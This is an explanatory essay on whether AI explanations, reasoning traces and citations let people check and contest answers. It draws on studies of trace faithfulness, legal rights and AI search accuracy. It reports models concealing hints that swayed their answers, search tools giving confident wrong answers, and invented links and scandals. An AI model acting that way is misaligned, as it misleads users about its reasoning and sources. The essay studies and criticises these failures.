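Missing steps were the hardest fault for readers to notice, and also the most common one when Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six models. Confident wording lowered the odds of a reader reporting an error by about 40%, but had no measurable effect on how far people agreed with the judgement or trusted the system. These readers were prompted by a direct question, while the people who saw the Brazil answer were not. That may be why so many of them did not challenge it, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

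### Are these the real reasons?

Leaving a step out of an explanation matters most when that step decided the answer. Many current models write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text that comes before the final answer and looks like a record of how the model reached it. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

Researchers usually can't observe what produced a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves by adding a misleading hint to a question. They then find the cases where the hint influenced the answer and check whether the model's text mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer, from 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download.

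| Where the model's text mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning trace | 55.4% |
| In both the trace and the final answer | about 32% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |
| Only in the final answer | 0.5% |

By these figures, models mentioned the hint in about 88% of their traces and about 33% of their final answers. The gap is wider for some models. In *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its traces and none of its answers, and Step-3.5-Flash mentioned it in 97.8% of traces and 3.0% of answers. Models also disclosed hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a worry for chatbots because users' opinions are a common source of social pressure.

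Someone who reads only the final answer will therefore miss most of these influences. Users of the best-known products may not be able to read the raw trace, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries of it. We can't tell from these counts whether a summary would keep the trace's mention of a hint.

Counting mentions of a hint may also make traces look less faithful than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a hint can act through the written steps without being named in them. In one example, the model reinterpreted "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay unobstructed, which led to the hinted answer. In another, it skipped options that it would otherwise have considered. The paper separates the effect a hint has through the written steps from the effect that bypasses them, and counts only the second as unfaithfulness. This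 distinction is useful for measuring faithfulness, but it does little for users. A user might notice that the reading of "electrical path" is strained and still not know why the model chose it.

### What traces do to the people who read them

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow a solution but could seldom produce one. Each judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct, and half of them were. Each group had 25 people.

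| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation written afterwards to defend the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |

(A fifth group, which saw arguments for and against each answer, accepted the fewest wrong ones, at 46.9%.)

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, showing people traces raised their acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. For traces, these figures are weaker than the paper's conclusion that traces and after-the-fact explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right. With about 100 judgements in each cell, differences of a few points mean very little, and even the 15 points are only modest evidence that traces help. The experiment gives no evidence that traces protect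 readers from wrong answers.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they said it hadn't helped. They found the traces helpful in this way less often (56.5% of the time) than the explanations written afterwards (83.0%). Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those explanations, so they could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answers.

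Many users mistake a chatbot's response for an account of how it reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses showed at least partly faithfully how it had reached its answers, particularly when the responses went step by step or cited sources. Some participants who knew more about language models strongly disagreed, including one who said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

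Showing the reasons behind an answer can also increase people's trust in a system and their sense of control. *Watching AI Think* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who could inspect and edit a model's chain of reasoning felt more in control and more confident, and were more aware of the assumptions behind the answer. In another experiment it cites, explanations given in conversation improved people's understanding and trust but increased overreliance. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that their display of evidence for each claim had a similar effect. Its openness may have made the whole system seem trustworthy, offsetting the doubts the display raised about the language model.

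### Judging the argument and judging the model

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates three qualities of an explanation: faithfulness, plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) and utility (whether it helps them do what they want). An explanation can have any of these without the others, and how much faithfulness matters depends on what the user wants the explanation for.

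A user who wants to know whether a particular answer is right can test the argument on its merits. Fok and Weld point out that people often reach a conclusion by intuition and justify it later, and that the justification can still be sound. If the chatbot took the date of 15 May from a web page and then made up a calculation to match, the calculation is unfaithful, but the homeowner can still use the postmark to find the mistake.

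An unfaithful explanation is useless to somebody who wants to know how the model works. A homeowner who sees the calculation may conclude that this chatbot counts days from the mailing date, and so trust it with a deadline in another county. That conclusion is unfounded if the chatbot never did the calculation. Auditors, developers and the loan applicant need faithful explanations for the same reason. If the bank's program gives low income as its reason but in fact refused the loan because of the applicant's address, the applicant can prove a higher income and still be refused.

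The two uses overlap when a reader can check only part of the argument. A reader can check a complete path through a maze without knowing where it came from. But most explanations include something the reader has to take on trust, and the origin of that part matters. The homeowner, for example, would want to know if the chatbot had only taken the 45-day rule from the wording of the question.

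## What an answer must contain to be contested

Most research on contestability is about people like the loan applicant, who have to get somebody else to change a decision.

Almada (2019) defined contestability as the possibility of human intervention, according to *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a design study of AI in public services. People can intervene after a decision, as when an applicant asks for a review, or much earlier, while developers are still choosing the data and the model. Alfrink and colleagues (2022) drew on this and other work to build a design framework. They want AI systems to be "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout their lives, with a set procedure connecting the people affected to the people in control. The framework lists five features:

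- built-in safeguards, such as a second program that checks decisions and refers disagreements to a person
- controls that let staff correct or override a decision
- explanations of how the system reached a decision and why the decision is justified
- a way to request review by a person with the authority to change the decision
- tools that let outsiders examine the system as a whole

The framework by Alfrink and colleagues also lists six practices for the organisation: anticipating harm before building anything, letting affected people argue over design choices, testing during development, monitoring after release, teaching staff the system's limits, and accepting outside oversight. By this standard, a bank that explained every refusal would still fall short if nobody there could reverse one. The framework was assembled from earlier papers, and *Contestable Camera Cars* notes that nobody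 had validated it.

### What European law grants

Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have a human intervene in an automated decision, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. This right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA that a score can count as a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

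Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. A person can ask an organisation what part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. This right also covers decisions that a human made using the system's output, such as a loan officer's refusal.

The AI Act's general application date remains 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 applies only to systems on the Act's high-risk list, so it may be of little use to an applicant before then.

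### Why explanations may not be enough

A refused applicant can accept the refusal and ask what to change before applying again, which researchers call recourse, or argue that the refusal was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence an applicant needs to make that argument.

They hold the bank to its own standards. Suppose the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80%. It can't observe that chance, so it uses a model's estimate, based on whatever its files record about the applicant. In symbols, the bank should approve if *p*(*x*) > 0.8, where *x* is the applicant's true details and *p* is the true chance of repayment for people with those details. It actually approves if *p̂*(*x̃*) > 0.8, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is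 the bank's record. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of error, from the strongest ground for reversing a refusal to the weakest:

| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The applicant would in fact repay | New facts that outweigh the old ones |
| Epistemic | The applicant's true details justify approval | Errors in the record; equally good models that disagree |
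| Somewhere contestable | The model decides wrongly about some similar applicant | An explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is off for some similar applicant | An explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

They argue that common kinds of explanation reach only the two lower levels. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "had your income been $5,000 higher, you would have got the loan". Another kind estimates whether each detail pushed the score up or down. Both describe how the model treats cases close to the applicant's, and a mistake about a nearby case doesn't prove a mistake about the applicant's own.

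Suppose the bank refuses a request for $10,000, and the explanation reveals that it would have approved $12,000. This looks like an error, because a larger loan is usually harder to repay. But two different errors could produce the same explanation:

| Chance of repayment | $10,000 loan | $12,000 loan |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 70% (refused) | 82% (approved) |
| Truth, if the model is wrong about the larger loan | 70% | 66% |
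| Truth, if the model is wrong about the smaller loan | 85% | 82% |

In the middle row, the refusal was right and the bank would have been wrong to approve the larger loan. The applicant has grounds to contest the refusal only in the bottom row. The explanation can't be used to determine which row is true, because it contains only the model's estimates.

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore look for better evidence. One source is disagreement among models. A bank could train many models that are about as accurate as the one it uses, simply by varying arbitrary choices such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose it trains 100, and 65 refuse the applicant while 35 approve. If the applicant's details justify approval, 65 of the models are wrong, and if they justify refusal, 35 are. Either way, a model drawn at random has at least a 35% chance of getting this case wrong. The general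 rule is

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse).

Freiesleben and colleagues say this evidence can be enough to reverse a decision, which seems too strong. The 35% describes the bank's method of picking a model. It isn't the chance that this refusal was wrong, since all 65 models that refuse may be right. But the split does show that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for a person to look at the case. Even if all 100 models refused, and the formula gave a minimum of zero, the refusal could still be wrong, because the models could all be making the same mistake.

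Errors in the record are simpler to contest. The bank's file might include a court judgment against somebody else with the same name. If the applicant proves this, and the model approves the corrected file, the bank can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. To find such errors, applicants need to see the data the bank holds on them. They also need what Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access, a chance to run the model on a limited number of other inputs.

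New facts can also overturn a decision that was reasonable on the old ones. If a program accuses a student of cheating, the student might produce early drafts and a version history that the program never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence never raises the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions make the best possible use of that evidence. But a program built to read exam answers can't evaluate drafts, so the student has to convince a person.

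They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this evidence. The right to express a point of view could include presenting new facts, and under the regulation's preamble, organisations should correct inaccurate data. They also acknowledge likely objections: training extra models costs money, what-if access could expose trade secrets, and someone has to read everything applicants send in.

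### What a counterfactual can show

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard for evidence. They consider evidence sufficient if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review, even if it doesn't prove that the decision should be reversed. An odd result for a $12,000 loan might meet this standard even though it fails the higher one.

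A single counterfactual can be enough to challenge a decision as discriminatory, a case that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If a job applicant learns that "had you been white, you would have been offered an interview", the employer can't answer that the prediction was accurate, because the objection is to using race at all.

To contest a rejection, a job applicant usually needs more than a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the outcome. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests, and the rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit. His case depended on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with better test scores. But he also had to connect his scores to his illness and show that the illness didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this,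 which another applicant with the same scores might not have.

Checking for discrimination can also take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With *n* protected characteristics and one alternative value for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

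Other errors are harder to find this way. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's program predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue and gives his vegan diet as the reason. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But this man has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't fit him. He can contest the prediction on those grounds only if he knows a good deal about both iron and his illness.

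In another example, a bank refuses a mortgage because its record of the applicant's debts is out of date. A counterfactual about her debt-to-income ratio would alert her to the error, but the bank might give her one about a different factor. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply ask her to confirm the record, which fits Freiesleben and colleagues' argument for letting people see their data.

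An organisation that doesn't want a challenge can also choose a true but useless counterfactual, such as "had you had a PhD, you would have got the job". Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to test their own counterfactuals, with help from case workers who know the law and the system. The number of tests would need a limit, since someone with unlimited tries could reconstruct the model or extract private data. They leave open how much of this risk is acceptable.

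### What people want when they contest a decision

Neither paper tested its proposals on people. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. They showed each person a fictional letter in which the city said it had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental and threatened a fine of up to €21,750. The researchers modelled the AI system mentioned in the letter on one that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use.

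The interviewees then saw a list of the details that had raised the risk score, a kind of explanation that researchers often propose. The top entries were "Street code +3.87" and "Anonymous reporter yes/no +2.5". Every interviewee mainly wanted to know why the system had picked them out, but couldn't learn this from the list. One asked not to be given "these numbers" and said, "There has to be a concrete reasoning behind it."

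A concrete reason would have told people how to respond. Someone accused of renting without a licence can send in the licence. Someone who never rented the home out has a harder task, because it is difficult to prove that nothing happened. People began to question the system itself mainly in this situation. Most of those who knew little about AI weren't interested in how it worked, because they couldn't see how to use that in an objection. People with experience in AI fairness wanted details of the model and its development.

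The interviewees generally wanted a human reviewer, and many wanted an informed third party on their side. They also thought it unfair to have to correct the system's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. They were reacting to an invented accusation, so people facing a real fine might behave differently.

Some people already have a helper of this kind in social counsellors, who advise them on dealing with welfare agencies. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with counsellors to study what the counsellors needed to know, set requirements, and build and evaluate interfaces for understanding and contesting the output of a system that detects welfare fraud.

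The counsellors prioritized procedural information and tools for exploring the system's predictions. They wanted explanations to be short, simple and written with the client's possible feelings in mind. Explanations helped them find grounds for a challenge and talk to clients, and a conversational format let them ask whatever they needed to. But human intervention remained crucial. The study is good evidence of what counsellors find useful, but researchers would need to follow real cases to their outcomes to learn whether such an interface gets more wrongful accusations reversed.

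Even a well-supported objection may fail because the organisation resists it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 real disputes, including the protests that made the UK withdraw an algorithm for grading school-leaving exams. Organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, restricted people's ability to object, or made concessions to gain time. Success was often partial or reversible, and depended on things like publicity, allies and enforcement as well as the merits of the objection. The study covers prominent, well-documented cases, so less prominent complaints may go differently.

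Contesting individual decisions also can't fix a bad policy. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) asked 14 experts on AI regulation about a French system that scores 13 million households for the risk of welfare fraud. About 100,000 of those households face detailed investigation each year. The experts stressed that neither explanations nor appeals are effective if the policy behind a system is flawed.

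### Argument graphs

Some researchers want to make the answer itself easier to dispute. An argument graph splits an answer into claims and records which ones support or attack which others. In the version that Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) describe in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, each claim starts with a base score from 0 to 1, and each link has a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it matters. A formula then works out the final strength of every claim. One such formula, called DF-QuAD, first computes a balance:

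balance = product of (1 − strength) over all attackers − product of (1 − strength) over all supporters.

Each strength is first multiplied by the weight of its link. If a claim has no attackers or no supporters, the missing product is set to 1. The claim's score then moves from its base score by a fraction equal to the size of the balance, toward 1 if the balance is positive and toward 0 if it is negative.

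Suppose a chatbot presents its answer about the tax appeal as a graph, with all link weights set to 1. "The deadline is 15 May" has a base score of 0.5. "The county mailed the notice on 31 March" supports it with a strength of 0.8, and "Last year's deadline was 1 May" attacks it with a strength of 0.3. The balance is (1 − 0.3) − (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so the deadline claim's score rises halfway from 0.5 to 1, to 0.75.

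The homeowner adds "The postmark says 20 March", with a strength of 0.9, as an attack on the mailing claim. That claim's balance is (1 − 0.9) − 1 = −0.9, so its strength falls from 0.8 to 0.08. The deadline claim's balance becomes (1 − 0.3) − (1 − 0.08) = −0.22, and its strength falls to 0.39. If the chatbot accepts only claims that score above 0.5, it must withdraw the 15 May deadline, and the homeowner can see how disputing one premise changed the conclusion.

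The example also shows that the chatbot can accept a claim even when the only reason for it has almost no strength left. Suppose the homeowner then objects, reasonably, that last year's deadline is irrelevant, and sets the weight of that link to 0. The balance becomes 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, and the deadline claim rises to 0.54, so the chatbot would accept 15 May again. This result depends on a base score of 0.5 and a cut-off of 0.5, and nothing in the county's rules justifies either number. The graph also can't produce the right date, 4 May, unless somebody adds it as a claim.

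Yin and colleagues use "contesting" in an unusual sense. The user picks how strong a conclusion should be, and an algorithm adjusts the link weights until the conclusion reaches that strength. This makes sense for film recommendations, one of their examples, where the weights represent how much a viewer cares about acting or writing. For a question of fact, it would let the homeowner make the graph support any deadline. The algorithm worked well on artificial graphs, but these tests didn't involve users. Yin and colleagues also cite a system by Freedman and colleagues (2025) that suits factual questions better. It checks claims using language models and graphs, and people can contest a result by changing a base score or adding an argument.

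### Both sides of the case

A chatbot can also invite users to contest an answer by giving the best case for each side in plain prose. Ordinary explanations tend to persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and an opposing case might counteract that.

The evidence for showing users both sides is mildly encouraging. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, the group that saw arguments for and against each answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who read GPT-3.5's arguments both for and against a claim relied less on wrong explanations than people who read only one side, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who read Wikipedia passages.

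Khan and colleagues (2024) got a stronger result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. The models could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. The judges therefore had some solid evidence, which readers of two fluent but unsupported arguments don't have.

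Readers can make more mistakes when a chatbot gives both sides but conceals which one it favours. If the chatbot's view would be right 86% of the time and readers choose the correct side 75% of the time, they get 11 more answers in every hundred wrong than if they had accepted its view. Two-sided answers therefore make most sense where the AI is not much more accurate than its readers, or where the question is a matter of judgment, such as whether an appeal is worthwhile.

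### Reasons put as questions

An answer can also present its reasoning as a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023), 204 people judged whether statements on divisive subjects were logically valid. They spotted more of the flawed statements when an AI system put the relevant information as a question than when it explained the flaw or gave no help.

However, the AI in this experiment was always right, so the result shows that a question can help people see a flaw the AI has already found, but not that it helps them catch the AI's own mistakes. A leading question from a mistaken AI could steer people to the wrong conclusion and make them feel they had reached it themselves. A neutral question about something the user can look up is safer. For example, "What date is on the postmark?" would prompt the homeowner to check the envelope even if the chatbot had the date wrong.

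### What carries over to chat answers

The most useful lesson for chatbots is to show people the facts about them that the answer depends on. Errors in the record gave the loan applicant one of the clearest grounds for a challenge, and the homeowner can use the postmark in the same way. A chatbot could write: "The deadline is 45 days after the county mailed your notice. Assuming that was 31 March, the deadline is 15 May. If the postmark shows a different date, count from that date." The last sentence works like a counterfactual chosen to help the user check the answer. The homeowner still needs a source for the 45-day rule.

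What-if access is easy to provide in a chat, because the user can type in another date and ask again. But the result is harder to interpret than it would be with a bank's scoring model. That model normally gives the same output for the same input, so a changed decision must come from the changed detail. A chatbot's answer can also change by chance, or because the user seems to want a different one.

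Appeals are harder to adapt to chat answers. The homeowner can ignore a bad answer and often needs no appeal, but most chat users who want to appeal have nobody to appeal to. Their history may keep the conversation, but it doesn't record what produced the answer, and no reviewer is obliged to read their objection. People are even worse off when an answer harms them without their knowledge, as when Meta's chatbot invented scandals about New York lawmakers.

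When an official relies on a chatbot, the person affected again needs a way to appeal. Suppose a county clerk asks a chatbot whether the homeowner's appeal arrived in time, accepts a wrong answer, and rejects the appeal. The homeowner faces a binding decision and has never seen the reasoning behind it. Even in Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR might not help, because a person made the decision. The homeowner could contest it properly only if the clerk had kept the chatbot's answer and the facts behind it, and if someone with the power to reinstate the appeal were required to check the postmark.

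## Links to sources

The homeowner can check the mailing date against the postmark, but only the county can confirm the 45-day rule. A chatbot can help by linking to the county's page. The link works as a check only if the chatbot finds an accurate, current page, writes a claim that matches it, and attaches the link to that claim. The homeowner then has to open the page and compare it with the claim.

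Any of these steps can fail. The search might turn up last year's notice. The model might write "45 days from the day you receive the notice" when, according to the page, the 45 days start on the day of mailing. It might get the rule right but link to the county's home page, so the homeowner has to search for the rule. The homeowner might also feel reassured by the link and never open it.

### Precision and recall

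Researchers use two measures of how well links support an answer. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim beside them. Citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation, not counting statements that need no source.

Suppose an answer about tax appeals makes 10 factual claims and has 12 links, spread over 8 of the claims. A reader opens all 12 pages and finds the linked claim on 9 of them, so precision is 9/12, or 75%. Three of the claims have two good links each, so the 9 good links cover only 6 claims, and recall is 6/10, or 60%.

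A system can have high precision and low recall, or the reverse. An answer with one good link and nine unsupported claims has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. A system could also attach the same eight pages to all ten claims. If exactly one page supported each claim, recall would be 100%, but only 10 of the 80 links would be good, a precision of 12.5%. A reader would often have to check several pages to find the right one.

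Neither measure shows whether a claim is true. A claim that accurately repeats an outdated notice counts as supported, and a true claim without a link counts as unsupported. Scorers also have to use judgment in some cases. For example, if one page gives the 45-day rule and another gives the mailing date, the two together support 15 May, though neither page states that date.

### Finding a page that exists

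*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a March 2025 report by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in Columbia Journalism Review, tested whether eight AI search tools could find the article an excerpt came from. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, a test version of Grok-3, and Gemini. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

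When the tools couldn't find the article, they usually gave a wrong or speculative answer instead of declining. Paid versions gave more answers that were confident but wrong than free versions did. Some links were made up, and others led to copies of the article on other sites. Licensing deals did not guarantee that a publisher's articles would be cited accurately. However, few people use a chatbot to identify an article from a quotation, and some of the publishers blocked the tools' software from reading their sites. The test is therefore better evidence that the tools answered anyway when a search failed than of how often they cite wrongly on ordinary questions.

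In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a broader study of AI assistants' answers about news. It found significant issues of some kind in 45% of the answers and sourcing problems in 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). "Sourcing problems" is a wide category, so the 31% can't be converted into a precision or recall score.

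In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted made-up links in AI answers by testing whether each link opened. If one didn't, they looked for an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, and treated the link as made up if they found none. These are some of their results for systems from 2025. The first two are research agents, which run many searches and write a long report.

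| | Links that did not open | Links that apparently never existed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |

The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" links may have led to real pages that it never copied. This error would make the figures too high, although Rao and colleagues describe them as lower bounds. About two thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's agent had once worked, so it had probably found them in an outdated index. None of GPT-4o's broken links had an archived copy, which suggests that the model composed the addresses itself.

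In a second test, GPT-5.1 gave more links per question than Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 46 versus 11), but a larger share of them failed (8.5% versus 4.2%). With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the failure rate ranged from 4.0% on mathematics questions to 17.4% on healthcare questions, where a missing source could matter a great deal.

Dead links are also the easiest fault to fix, because software can test a link before the user sees it. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, the share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Elsewhere the paper classifies 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which is inconsistent with the 0.6%.) The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A much smaller model,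 GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept returning links that had just failed.

A reader can be misinformed even when a link works and the page says exactly what the answer says. A faithful summary of a fictional page would score perfectly on both precision and recall. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes a ProPublica reporter's fear that he had missed something major in a story after he ran into a feedback loop between Google's unreliable answers and the fictional website of a real company.

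### Whether the page supports the claim

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above many of its search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that about one in nine of the claims they checked lacked support in the cited pages. They ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into single claims and compared 98,020 of them with the text of the cited pages.

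| What the cited pages show | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They state the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| They support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gives that time for 2025) |
| They disagree with each other | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page has 2023) |
| They contradict it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a page says it loops around without entering orbit) |
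| They don't mention it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella |

The last three rows add up to the 11.0%. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, but the figure could be too high. The researchers didn't read social media or video sites, which supplied about 14% of the links, so a claim whose only source was a YouTube video counted as unsupported. Xu and colleagues calculate that the rate could be as low as about 5.3% if the unread pages supported every doubtful claim they might have supported. That estimate is too low, because a video can't remove a contradiction on another cited page. If the unread pages supported only the claims that no other cited page mentioned, the rate is about 6.7%.

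Only 48% of the claims in the climate category passed, mainly because weather pages had changed by the time the software read them. Google may have reported the forecasts correctly.

But the 89% pass rate overstates how easily a reader can check a claim. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, and the typical overview cited eight. They didn't test whether the link nearest the claim led to the right page. This matters most for claims that no cited page mentions, which were the most common failure and are the slowest to confirm. A reader can spot the mistake about Artemis II from one sentence on the right page, but has to go through every cited page to establish that none supports the claim about AXS.

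Citing more credible websites may not help much. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.045) between the credibility of an overview's sources and the share of its claims those sources supported. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the whole first page of search results. The top search result scored slightly higher than the cited sites.

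### How research agents lose the evidence

When a reader can't find a research agent's claim on the cited page, the claim has often changed as one model passed it to another, although the reader may conclude that the AI made it up. These agents usually consist of several models. One summarises web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and a coordinating model assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person.

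They examined three systems that led a ranking of open-source research agents in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. For sentences sampled from each model's output, they asked whether the text the model had received supported the sentence, and whether the right citations had come along with it. A sentence could fail in four ways:

- Nothing in the model's input supported it.
- The input supported it, but that part of the input had no citation.
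- The input had a citation, but the model dropped it.
- The model kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

Models that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in the fewest sentences, 0.9% in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, the model that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. The coordinating model introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports. Only about 31% of those were claims that its input didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, so the model usually had the evidence but failed to cite it correctly.

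So if the homeowner can't find the 45-day rule on the linked page, the rule may still be right, and it makes sense to look elsewhere on the county's site before rejecting it. To reduce citation errors, Hirsch and colleagues told the coordinating model to avoid uncited information and gave it excerpts from the original pages instead of another model's notes. These changes raised citation recall by 5% and precision by 3 to 7 percentage points without making the reports worse. The study's error rates are rough, because it used 20 research tasks and its automated judge matched people's final verdicts on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

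### Links that nobody opens

Better citations help only readers who open them, and people rarely do in ordinary searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview*. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They also ended their browsing session more often on pages with an overview (26%, compared with 16%).

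The 1% figure may be slightly low, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links and only the next page each person visited. Even so, if 1,000 people saw an overview that made a false claim and linked to a page refuting it, about 10 would open a cited page, and some of them would open a different one.

People may ask different sorts of questions when overviews appear, so this comparison can't show that the overviews reduced clicking. Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested this with an experiment in January and February 2026, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people to install a browser extension that hid the overviews from a randomly chosen group. On searches that would trigger an overview, people who could see it clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times per search, and people who couldn't clicked 0.61 times. The overviews therefore cut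 clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% in the revised analysis Agarwal (2026) presented in July. People found it just as easy to get information when the overviews were hidden.

An AI summary full of links thus leads people to read fewer sources than a plain list of results does. Some of the lost clicks were surely unnecessary, such as those to check the year a film came out. Neither study shows whether people clicked more when a mistake would have had consequences for them. Chatbot users may click more often. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, but that could include people who open a link only once a month.

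Links also influence people who don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones, and less trust when they had checked them. What they found on the page may have lowered their trust, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with a sample representative of the US population, links raised trust even when they were wrong or invented. People with more trust in AI search clicked more often but spent less time evaluating the results.

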